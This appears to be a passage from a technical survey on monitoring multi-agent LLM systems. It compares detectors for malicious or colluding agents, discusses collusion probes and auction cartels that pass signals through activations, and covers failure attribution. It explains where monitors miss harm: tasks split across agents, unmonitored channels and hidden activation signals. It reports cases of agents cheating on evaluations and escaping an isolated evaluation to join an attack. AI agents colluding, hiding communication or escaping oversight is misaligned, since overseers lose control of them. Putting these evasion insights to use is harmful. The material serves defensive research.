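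Malicious agents can look less suspect than honest ones even when they are in the minority. With five honest agents and three malicious ones, the ranking is correct if the honest agents all agree, because they score −0.625 and the malicious ones score a more suspect −0.375. But if the honest agents do unrelated jobs and have zero similarity to each other, each scores −0.125 and looks more suspect than the malicious agents. Most tests give every agent the same question, which makes honest agents alike, but the workers at the refund desk have different jobs.

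This can also happen without a malicious agent. In the kettle run, the manager, the payment worker and the checking worker all write about a kettle. If another worker read the customer's request and correctly wrote about a coat, it would be the outlier.

Training changes the similarities, so the example can't show how often BlindGuard makes this mistake. *GroupGuard* (2026) proposes a detector for coordinated groups and notes that most existing defences focus on individual agents.

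### Explaining why an agent was flagged

A reviewer given only an agent's name and score still has to read everything the agent wrote. XG-Guard, described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also highlights the suspicious words. Like BlindGuard, it trains only on normal runs.

XG-Guard makes one vector for each agent's whole message and one for each token in it. After mixing in the neighbours' vectors, it averages over all agents to find the theme of the conversation, once from the whole messages and once from the tokens. An agent gets a message score for its distance from the first theme and a token score for the average distance of its tokens from the second. The final score is

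message score + c × token score

where c is the covariance between the two sets of scores. If they rank the agents in opposite orders, c is negative and reverses the token scores. This helps when a few very unusual words have pulled the theme towards the malicious agents, but it assumes that the whole-message scores are right. In tool attacks on the star, the AUC was 99% with this weighting and 47% with a simple average of the two scores. Using whole messages alone gave 91%.

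XG-Guard calculates each token's share of the blame by multiplying the same weight by the token's distance from the theme. In one example it highlighted "find the personal details", which would help a reviewer. It sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because the encoder stores information about the surrounding words in punctuation tokens. Pan and colleagues give examples of the highlights but don't measure whether they help people find faults.

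They did compare XG-Guard with the two earlier detectors under the same conditions, again with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives percentages averaged over the four graphs.

| Attack | AUC: G-Safeguard | AUC: BlindGuard | AUC: XG-Guard | Attack success: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, commonsense | 99.6 | 77.9 | 89.7 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
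| Prompt, exam questions | 99.0 | 83.2 | 93.2 | 36.8 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Prompt, school maths | 98.8 | 66.6 | 97.8 | 15.4 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| Tool | 99.4 | 85.8 | 99.2 | 41.4 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| Memory, open questions | 99.2 | 81.3 | 99.2 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| Memory, commonsense | 95.8 | 74.3 | 93.8 | 25.1 | 5.4 | 14.4 | 2.1 |

XG-Guard comes close to G-Safeguard without needing labelled attacks. Pan and colleagues write that its AUC exceeds 90% in every setting, but it was 87% in the chain and just under 90% in the tree for prompt attacks on commonsense questions.

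Ranking suspect agents more accurately did not always reduce the damage. When agents arranged in a tree answered exam questions, XG-Guard had an AUC of 92%, compared with 81% for BlindGuard, yet attack success was 20.7% with XG-Guard and 18.0% with BlindGuard. Some wrong answers are the agents' own mistakes, and the harm a malicious agent does also depends on which agents it can reach.

### Checking a message before delivery

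These three detectors judge an agent by what it has already written. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks a message before the recipient reads it. It makes a vector for each agent from the agent's role, memory, tools and past messages, then attaches the new message's vector to the recipient and zeros to every other agent. A two-layer graph neural network estimates how the message would affect agents up to two steps away, and a summary of all the agents' vectors represents the whole system.

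To decide whether the predicted result is normal, SAIGuard uses a decoder, a network trained to reproduce the agents' vectors from harmless runs. It reproduces familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. The limit comes from the errors on harmless runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of an error from the median. If the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. SAIGuard flags the message if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, exceeds its threshold. It blocks harmful messages from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, it discards the message and has the sender write it again.

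Shi and colleagues tested all four detectors on eight agents with three attacks in each run. They added a communication attack, which alters messages in transit between honest agents. The table shows attack success as a percentage, averaged over the four graphs.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 19.3 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
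| Tool | 54.1 | 18.1 | 28.1 | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| Memory | 51.2 | 39.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 3.4 |
| Communication | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 5.4 |

SAIGuard's average ranged from 4.6% in the star graph to 6.6% in the random graph. Its overall lead over XG-Guard was 11 points, but about nine of these came from memory attacks. The two were nearly equal on prompt attacks, and G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard on prompt attacks in the star graph, with 7.1% against 10.2%.

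SAIGuard can also act earlier than the other detectors, because it replaces malicious prompts with harmless ones when it detects them, while the others have to wait for the first wrong answers. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for checking early than for SAIGuard's way of predicting a message's effects. When Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard without the simulation, it still found 96.7% of harmful messages, compared with 99.0% for the full version.

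Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Pan and colleagues report 4.3% for XG-Guard under memory attacks on open questions, and Shi and colleagues report 39.0% for the same detector and question set. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues count wrong or malicious agents, while Shi and colleagues count successful attacks.

In one test, 98.4% of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were harmful. If three in eight of the messages tested were harmful, as in the usual set-up, its false-alarm rate was about 1%. At the refund desk, where ten of 40,000 messages a day are harmful, the same rates would produce about 400 false alarms a day alongside the ten correct ones. Reviewers could read nearly all of the flagged messages, but they would have no time to look at the rest of each run.

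### The pilot with six agents

Shi and colleagues motivate the system-wide check with a pilot study. They ran the same task twice with six agents, once normally and once with a tool attack on one agent, and measured

deviation = ‖attacked state − normal state‖ / ‖normal state‖ × 100%

No agent deviated by more than 3.00%, but the system's overall state deviated by 51.78%. The paper concludes that communication amplifies small local disturbances.

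The measure does not establish this, because the result depends on how they combined the six states into one, which they do not specify. Suppose two agents have the states 100 and −98, so their sum is 2. If the first state rises by 1%, to 101, the sum rises by 50%, to 3, even though nothing has spread from one agent to the other. The percentage is large only because the normal sum is close to zero.

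Other ways of combining the states would give a different answer. If the researchers had concatenated the six vectors, the system's deviation could not have exceeded 3%. If they had averaged them, a deviation of 51.78% would require the average vector to be less than 6% as long as a typical agent's vector, so the agents' vectors would have to cancel out almost completely. They may instead have used a pooling method that exaggerates differences. A better test of amplification would follow the six agents over several rounds and compare how many take a harmful action with and without the attack.

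The pilot illustrates why monitoring agents one at a time may be insufficient. But when Shi and colleagues removed the system-wide part of SAIGuard's training objective, the detection rate fell only from 99.0% to 98.3%.

### A language model as the detector

SentinelAgent also works with a graph, but it uses language models to inspect the nodes, edges and paths instead of computing a distance between vectors. One model checks the nodes for forbidden requests and invented tool calls. Another checks the edges for messages that carry a hidden instruction or depart from the task. SentinelAgent then compares each path with a library of known attack paths. If a path matches, it repeats the checks along that path to a stricter standard. If the checks still find nothing wrong, a member of the security staff decides.

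An operator can tell such a detector what is forbidden, so it doesn't have to treat everything unusual as suspicious. He and colleagues decided against treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack, because this would raise too many false alarms. In their detector, a language model drafts rules from each agent's role and permissions, and security experts correct them. The detector's performance therefore depends on the quality of these rules, and it uses far more computing power than a small graph network.

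There is also much less evidence for SentinelAgent. In tests by He and colleagues, it detected the planted attacks in a three-agent email assistant and in Magentic-One, a general-purpose Microsoft system in which a central agent directs specialised workers. However, the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

### Unusual behaviour and unfamiliar attacks

Miao and colleagues describe a case in which the unusual agents were not the harmful ones. On a probability question about a pupil's homework, BlindGuard flagged honest agents that reasoned or formatted their answers differently from the rest, and it missed malicious agents whose wrong answers stayed on topic. Honest mistakes often stay on topic too. For example, the vector for "refund the kettle" would be close to the one for "refund the coat".

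In runs without any attack, the share of correct answers was 90% or 100% without a defence, depending on the question set, and fell by at most 1.7 points with BlindGuard. This is weak evidence that the detector leaves honest agents alone, because the rule of isolating the top three would have cut off three honest agents in every run. Accuracy barely fell because several agents answered the same question and the majority decided.

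G-Safeguard has the opposite weakness, because it is trained to detect particular kinds of harm. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, its average AUC was 61%, compared with 95% in their main comparison. BlindGuard reached 76% in the same transfer test, and attacks succeeded less often with it in three of the four graphs. An operator who expects unfamiliar attacks therefore has some reason to prefer a detector trained on normal runs, but the test covered only one change of attack type and used the same kind of question.

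*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) gives both detectors a harder test by applying them to a different kind of system, a recommender in which some agents represent users and others represent products. G-Safeguard reduced the contamination of user agents in every case, and BlindGuard reduced it moderately in most. But the researchers had rebuilt BlindGuard's encoder to suit the new graph, so an operator shouldn't expect to install it unchanged.

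These tests less often include harm that nobody planted. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) includes 2,000 runs in which unsafe behaviour arose without a planted attacker. In these runs the detectors score only the agent that gives the final answer, whereas with planted attackers they score every agent. The paper also recalibrates each detector on harmless traffic, as an operator would have to do.

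Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agents Go Rogue* that graph detectors assume obvious attacks and agents that take turns in synchronised rounds. Their alternative uses activations, the internal signals of the agents' own models. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 0.94 out of 1 against less obvious attacks in synchronised rounds, 0.22 more than the graph-based methods. It requires access to the models' internals, which companies that sell models as a service generally don't provide.

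### Cutting off an agent or repairing its message

The harm from a false alarm depends on which agent is isolated. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, BlindGuard isolated the honest agent at the centre of a star. This stopped the attack because the outer agents could reach each other only through the centre. It did little harm because each outer agent could answer the question alone. At the refund desk, cutting the manager's outgoing channels would leave all four workers without instructions. Isolating the payment worker would stop every refund, including the correct ones.

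This kind of isolation scores well on a test that counts only attack success, because agents that receive no messages cannot be misled by them. Experimenters should therefore also report how many tasks the system completes. SAIGuard, which repairs messages, answered 90% of questions correctly on average, compared with 80% for G-Safeguard and XG-Guard. For prompt attacks, however, SAIGuard and G-Safeguard differed by less than a percentage point. Some of the overall gain must also come from SAIGuard's earlier intervention, and no experiment compared repair with isolation using the same detector and timing.

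Rewriting a message works best if someone altered it in transit. If the sender is working from a false record, the new message will repeat the error, and the manager at the refund desk would again ask for the kettle to be refunded. The desk could instead hold the suspicious instruction until a person has checked it against the customer's request, while other refunds continue. Xu and colleagues instead use the activations to restore a compromised agent to normal operation.

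### Ranking agents for human review

Most of these tests measure whether an anomaly score ranks malicious agents above honest ones during an attack. Such a ranking seems well suited to deciding what people should read, but the refund desk's reviewers would need to use it to find ten harmful runs among 1,000.

A high AUC is not enough for that. Suppose an operator scores each run by its highest-scoring agent, and these run scores have an AUC of 90%. On average, a harmful run then ranks behind 10% of the 990 harmless ones, or 99 runs, and the reviewers can read only ten. Even with an AUC of 99%, about ten harmless runs rank ahead of the average harmful one. The reviewers might still do well if a few harmful runs rank at the top, but the operator can't tell from the AUC whether they do.

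Scores from different runs may not be comparable. BlindGuard compares an agent only with the others in the same run, so even a harmless run has a most unusual agent. A harmless run whose workers do varied jobs could get a higher score than a harmful run in which every agent repeats the same error. SAIGuard's reconstruction errors are easier to compare because its thresholds come from a large set of harmless runs. An operator could rank messages by how far they exceed their threshold.

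Review yield is the number of harmful items that people find with a given amount of reading. Measuring it would require a different experiment, with mostly harmless traffic. One group of reviewers would read the top-ranked runs without knowing which contained a fault, and a second group would read the same number of runs chosen at random. Half of each group would also see XG-Guard's highlights, to test whether the highlights save reading time or draw attention away from the real fault.

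## Experiments on misbehaviour spread across several agents

Suppose a company requires a person to approve any purchase above $10,000. A manager agent has to buy a set of laptops and splits the work between two purchasing agents, which each place an order for $6,000. The check correctly lets each order through because it is under the limit, but the company has now spent $12,000 on one purchase without approval, which can happen without any agent intending it.

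A more accurate check on each order would not help, because neither order shows the total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for business rules in general. In one of its examples, an agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and it makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but together they come to $270, so only a running total reveals the violation.

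For the laptops, the system also has to identify which orders belong together. A running total for each agent never passes $6,000, but a total for each purchase request reaches $12,000 if both orders carry the same request number. A total for each supplier may also reach $12,000, but it includes unrelated orders and so raises false alarms. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed detector depends on this matching, and they report no tests of it.

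They also describe cases that involve more than a sum:

| What happens | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions add up | Three $90 purchases exceed a $250 daily limit | Keep a running total |
| An amount changes after the check | An insurance customer's past losses of $210,000 pass a $250,000 limit, then a late document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check on the final amount |
| Several agents each dismiss a warning | Four warnings become one, so a case that needs review at three never gets it | Recount from the original documents |
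| Summaries lose detail | A reviewer sees one of five important facts and approves the case | Compare the decision with the original submission |

When several agents dismiss warnings, there may be no single agent at fault. The first dismissal leaves three warnings, which is still enough for a review, but the second leaves two, which is too few. An auditor looking for one faulty agent may therefore blame an agent only because it went second.

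*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) measured how often agents break rules that belong to another department. It used 200 workflows, 160 of them designed around a violation, and 17 agents that each knew only their own department's policy. Eight leading models had violation rates between 14% and 98%, with 21.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83.8% for GPT-5.4. The range suggests that some models are cautious even when they don't know the rule. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, where far fewer tasks would lead towards a violation.

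*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. The proof does not show how often this happens, but it means that an operator cannot certify a group by certifying its members one at a time.

### The manager's trace

If one manager delegated both laptop orders, its trace contains both instructions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call the manager's trace "the natural place to watch" for this reason. They are concerned with harmful requests that arrive as a series of harmless-looking parts. If a manager gives each part to a different worker, no worker's trace reveals the goal. A monitor that reads each worker's trace separately can then miss the goal, just as a monitor that reads a conversation one message at a time can.

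In their model, every agent has its own trace. A manager's instruction to a worker appears in the manager's trace as a sent message and in the worker's trace as a user request. Only an operator who controls every agent can merge all the traces in chronological order and monitor them as one. If a company's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, for example, the company can read the messages they exchange but not what the supplier's agent did between messages.

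The manager's trace can be incomplete even inside one company. If two departments each have a manager that delegates one laptop order, someone has to combine the managers' traces to see both orders. A worker might also place an order without reporting it, and then only the worker's trace or the payment system's records would show it.

Pramod and colleagues argue for this vantage point but did not test it on several agents. Their experiments with a single agent support the reasoning behind it. When harmful tasks arrived in parts, a monitor that read only the agent's current message detected 78% of them, while one that also read everything before it detected 94%, both with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

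The monitors' timing was less impressive. A first flag was well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. The monitor that read only the current message managed this on 33% of harmful tasks, and the one with the full history on 43%. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is a nuisance if it stops the run, but it may be good enough for choosing which traces people should read.

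Rereading the history at every message also uses many more tokens. With 40 messages of equal length, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages instead of 40.

### Detecting collusion from internal states

Agents may also collude, meaning that they work together against the operator's wishes. The messages a monitor can read may not reveal collusion, so several detectors use the agents' activations instead. These detectors usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something, such as deception, from a model's activations.

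Researchers mostly report the results as AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the graph-based detectors. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Here it equals the share of pairs, each with one colluding run and one honest run, in which the colluding run scores higher, with ties counted as half. If two colluding runs score 9 and 4 and two honest runs score 5 and 1, the colluding run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

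*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for collusion detectors. In its Core part, four agents discuss a decision and vote. Each scenario runs twice, once with honest agents and once with some agents secretly instructed to push for the wrong option. The Transfer part contains six other kinds of task, such as code review and news writing. In the Stego part, two blackjack players share hidden information through ordinary table talk.

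The researchers trained probes on Core alone and combined the agents' scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score in the group, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. All four models reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core, and the best method for each reached 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego. But on Transfer, the best method detected only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. If all ten harmful runs at the refund desk involved collusion, reviewers would receive about four of them, along with ten harmless runs.

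A probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which an operator may not have. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, therefore compare agents in pairs without any labels. Their method, J-PACT, translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to produce. For each word, it measures how much agents i and j share:

g(i, j) = √(zᵢ × zⱼ)

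where zᵢ is the word's share of agent i's list. J-PACT then subtracts the average of g over all pairings of i or j with an outsider, and replaces a negative result with zero.

Suppose "conceal" makes up 16% of agent A's list, 25% of B's, and 1% of C's and D's. The geometric mean of A's and B's shares is √(0.16 × 0.25) = 0.20. The same calculation for A and B's pairings with C and D gives an average of 0.045, so the difference is 0.155. J-PACT scores each pair by averaging these differences over the words the pair shares, and the run's score is that of its highest-scoring pair.

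The table shows the average AUROC over four models. The probe's figures are also averages over the ways of combining scores.

| Part of NARCBench | Probe | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 |

On Transfer, J-PACT was hardly better than guessing. Molinari and Bettineschi point out that the agents in Transfer have different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, so honest agents can share words because of their jobs. Transfer also provides only one observation of each agent, but that can't fully explain the result, because J-PACT still reached 0.781 on Core with one observation. Different roles are probably a large part of the problem, as they can be for similarity scores. The agents at the refund desk also have different roles.

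A J-PACT alert in a group of four agents also doesn't show which pair colluded. Each pair's outsiders are the other pair, so the method subtracts the same average from both. In 99% of the Core runs that it flagged, the top pair was either the colluders or the two honest agents, so the reviewer still has to read all four.

### Which of 9,900 pairs to watch

Agents can also send each other activations instead of text. This saves tokens but leaves no record in the transcript. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for these exchanges in simulated auctions, where some bidders formed a cartel to keep prices low.

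The monitor runs three tests. It first measures how far the transmitted vector differs from vectors sent in harmless exchanges. It then compares the receiver's likely bids with its bids in a matched run, preferably one in which the vector never arrived. The score from this comparison rises if the expected bid falls or the spread of likely bids changes. Finally, a second network looks for internal features that are rare in harmless exchanges.

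The average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different ones. In both cases, the targets for detection included collusion in ordinary text. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all running the same model, the AUROC for detecting collusion through vectors ranged from 0.917 to 1.000.

In the larger auctions, detection depended mostly on the comparison with a matched run. On its own, it had an AUROC of 1.000 in every setting, while the other two tests never exceeded 0.667. An operator would therefore need to run the receiver's decision a second time for each exchange, with everything else unchanged. The samples were also tiny. The AUROC of 0.917 comes from six comparisons, five of them correct and one tied. Because the experimenters used one fixed signal and told the receiver to expect it, the results are weak evidence about signals that agents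 might develop on their own.

Kaur and colleagues describe the monitoring load as small. The monitor inspected 20 exchanges over two auctioned items. With 100 bidders there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 directed pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately, so the number of inspected exchanges was 0.202% of the number of pairs. The 20 exchanges were not necessarily between 20 different pairs.

But the experimenters knew which exchanges to inspect, because a schedule paired the 20 cartel members with each other. The monitor inspected exactly those exchanges. An auditor without the schedule would have to guess. If 20 of the 9,900 pairs are colluding, a random choice of 20 pairs includes 20 × 20/9,900 = 0.04 of them on average, so it finds one about once in 25 attempts. The auditor would have to inspect about 340 pairs for an even chance of finding at least one. Random sampling was similarly bad at finding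 two messages that reveal harm only together. Kaur and colleagues did not test how the monitor performs when it can inspect only some of the exchanges.

A log of which agents exchange vectors would narrow the search. In this experiment, the log alone would have been enough to identify the cartel, because no other bidders exchanged vectors. If all 100 bidders did so at the same rate, the auditor would have 100 exchanges to inspect, 80 of them harmless. That is five times the reported load but still far below the 9,900 directed pairs among 100 bidders. At the refund desk, five agents form 20 directed pairs, but the communication graph has only eight channels.

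Auditors can avoid the pairs altogether by scoring each agent separately and then looking for a suspicious group. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, do this with a method from the study of disease clusters. For a possible group C, they calculate

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. For any given group size, the most suspicious group consists of the highest-scoring agents. With 100 agents, the auditor therefore has to compare only 99 groups. If four agents score 5, 4, 1 and 0, S is 2.9 for the top agent alone, 4.0 for the top two and 2.9 for the top three, so the method names the top two. It will miss colluders who don't stand out individually, which is the case that a comparison of pairs can catch.

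### Three pitfalls in testing collusion detectors

Mohsin and Rahman mainly ask what the probes detect. They ran 1,476 code reviews and 2,500 committee discussions, which used NARCBench's Core scenarios with three to eight agents. Some agents refused the secret instruction to collude. The table shows the results for the committee discussions.

| Pitfall | Result without the control | Result with the control |
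|---|---|---|
| Outcome leakage | Flagging any vote for the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote | The same rule detects nothing before the vote |
| Instruction presence | A probe separates colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 | The AUROC falls to 0.61 when the instruction is removed |
| Public-record ceiling | At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe detects 86% of attempts and a simple text classifier 20% | A classifier that knows every agent's public position detects 5% |

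Outcome leakage arises because the experimenters count collusion as successful when every colluder votes for the agreed option, so after the vote a monitor can read the result. Two language models that read the conversation had an AUROC of 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it. NARCBench's Core results have this problem because they come from after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman recommend scoring every attempt, successful or not, before the vote, when an operator could also still prevent the decision.

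The second pitfall is more serious. In earlier tests, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe using NARCBench's method, it could not tell agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations drift from normal, and it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

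Adding refusers to the training data did not solve the problem, although it seemed to at first. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when the experimenters removed the instruction from the text the model processed, though part of that fall may come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had received the instruction and never acted on it. Its reliance on the instruction also explains much of the success of the search for suspicious groups, which identified the colluders exactly in the committee test.

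To detect the decision to collude rather than the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its best version detected only 45% of collusion attempts. An operator could still use a detector of secret instructions to learn that someone has tampered with an agent, but it would also flag agents for review that had refused to collude.

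Kaur and colleagues' auction experiments partly avoid this pitfall. In the tests with 25 to 100 bidders, the harmless examples include cartel members whose private channel the experimenters had blocked, so recognising the cartel's goal is not enough to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

The public-record ceiling is the most that any monitor reading the public text could detect, and it matters when comparing such monitors with probes. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the agreed option in public before the vote, so a reader had little evidence to find. Mohsin and Rahman estimated the ceiling by labelling each agent's position in every round and training a classifier on the labels. The classifier detected 5% of attempts.

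The paper calls the 5% an upper bound, but its own text monitors found more. The simple text classifier found 20%, and Mistral-Small, a language model, found 25%, so the agents' wording evidently contains clues beyond their stated positions. The 5% is therefore a limit only on what can be detected from stated positions, and nobody yet knows how much a better text monitor could find. The probe's 86% is not a fair target for such a monitor, because much of it comes from the secret instruction.

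### Coordination without an instruction

Experiments in which nobody tells the agents to collude are rare, and their results conflict. Rose and colleagues had two agents approve or reject each other's work while a software fault stopped them from sending enough information for a proper check. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. The detectors they had trained on Core had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. A language model that read the agents' justifications and later reflections found reasoning about the coordination in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded or judged badly.

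Mohsin and Rahman tested a probe on published runs from the same set-up and got an AUROC of 0.50, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89. They explain that these agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two studies may disagree because they examined different text. If so, an auditor should read the messages between the agents as well as the reasons they give for an approval.

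Molinari and Bettineschi write that 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated around an exploit in September 2026 to cheat on their evaluation, using a channel that nobody monitored. The primary source is *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri, Logan Cross and colleagues. That paper also appeared in September, so the month may be when the case was published rather than when it happened. Its title also refers to whistleblowing. Reports from other agents would be another kind of evidence, which none of the detectors described here use.

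They also describe a larger case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation found an unmonitored message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Monitors on the planned channels would have missed both exchanges. An operator who draws a communication graph should therefore include every place where one agent can write and another can read, such as shared files and message boards. The operator can check the graph against the logs. If one agent reads something that another wrote and the graph has no route between them, the graph is missing a channel.

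## Recorded traces and the steps that must be observed to locate a failure

Complete logs record every step of a failed run, but someone still has to find the agent and the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Operators need this information to repair the system, and it also suggests where a monitor would be useful.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task of locating a failure and built the first benchmark for it, Who&When. They call an error decisive if correcting it and continuing the run from there would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

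The kettle run contains two such errors. The customer would have received the refund for the coat if the order worker had sent the right record, or if the manager had put the right order number in the instruction. The order worker's reply came first, so it is the cause. Correcting the final confirmation would not have changed the outcome, because the money had already gone.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for a specific question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

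### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the best methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Step accuracy has since improved a great deal.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best of Zhang, Yin and colleagues' three methods when not given the correct answer | 16.6% | 8.8% |
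| Five newer models, prompted directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing (EMFA) | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The third row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI and Anthropic models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Its percentages correspond to 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run changes a model's score on the long runs by 3.6 points.

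*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called EMFA. It starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the outputs that fed into it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It picks up to four candidate steps from these two searches, then uses a language model to judge which repair would have saved the run. When the researchers used only the loop search, without the tracing, step accuracy fell to 13.5% on short runs and 1.7% on long ones.

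Failures are still hard to locate partly because the records are incomplete. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and history that the agent saw. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When runs. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the missing material. Adding it raised a model's step accuracy from 16% to 28%, or from 17% to 30% if the model could search the trace. Early errors remained hard to find. In Magentic-One, the model located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

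The labels are also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it failed to. If the refund desk's manager is supposed to compare each record with the customer's request, the cause of the failure in the kettle run becomes the manager's instruction. The two $6,000 laptop orders are even harder to label, because correcting either would have kept the purchase under the limit. Under the Who&When rule, the first order is the cause only because it came first.

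A method can also score well by learning which positions in a run are usually labelled. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound and reports accuracy as a gain over a guess based on position alone. This confound may affect a result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself managed 14.3% at best when prompted. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information about the right step that is missing from the model's answers, but a classifier trained on labelled runs may also have learned which positions are likely.

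### How AgentSoV follows an error

All of these methods need a language model to process the trace. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small statistical model borrowed from factory engineering. "SoV" stands for stream of variation, a method for working out which station on a production line introduced a defect.

AgentSoV first groups the steps of a run into stages. A worker's instruction and reply might form one stage, for example. It then turns each stage's output into a short list of numbers, which the researchers call a virtual sensor. For tool calls, these include the number of calls that failed and the number of errors still unresolved. For text, they come from a sentence encoder. The model describes stage k with two equations:

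xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ + H zₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

Here xₖ is the hidden state of the run, uₖ is the information given to the stage, zₖ is a fault that enters there, and yₖ is the sensor's reading. The terms wₖ and vₖ are random noise. The matrix F determines how much of the previous state carries over, B and H determine how information and faults enter, and C determines what the sensor can measure. If several stages feed into one stage, the model averages what they pass on.

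AgentSoV learns F and B from fault-free runs. For a failed run, it predicts what each sensor would have read without faults and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the differences at all stages together.

Suppose each state is a single number and each stage doubles the deviation it inherits, so F is 2. A fault of size 1 at the first of three stages produces deviations of 1, 2 and 4. A detector that looks for the largest deviation would identify the third stage as the source, while AgentSoV would identify the first, because a fault at the third stage could not have caused the earlier deviations.

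### Choosing which stages to observe

If an operator can observe only b stages, AgentSoV chooses the set S that maximises

log det(Σ Iₛ + ηI)

where the sum runs over the stages in S. The matrix Iₛ measures how much the sensor at stage s reveals about each possible fault, compared with normal variation. I is the identity matrix, and the regulariser η is a small number that keeps the score finite when sensors duplicate each other.

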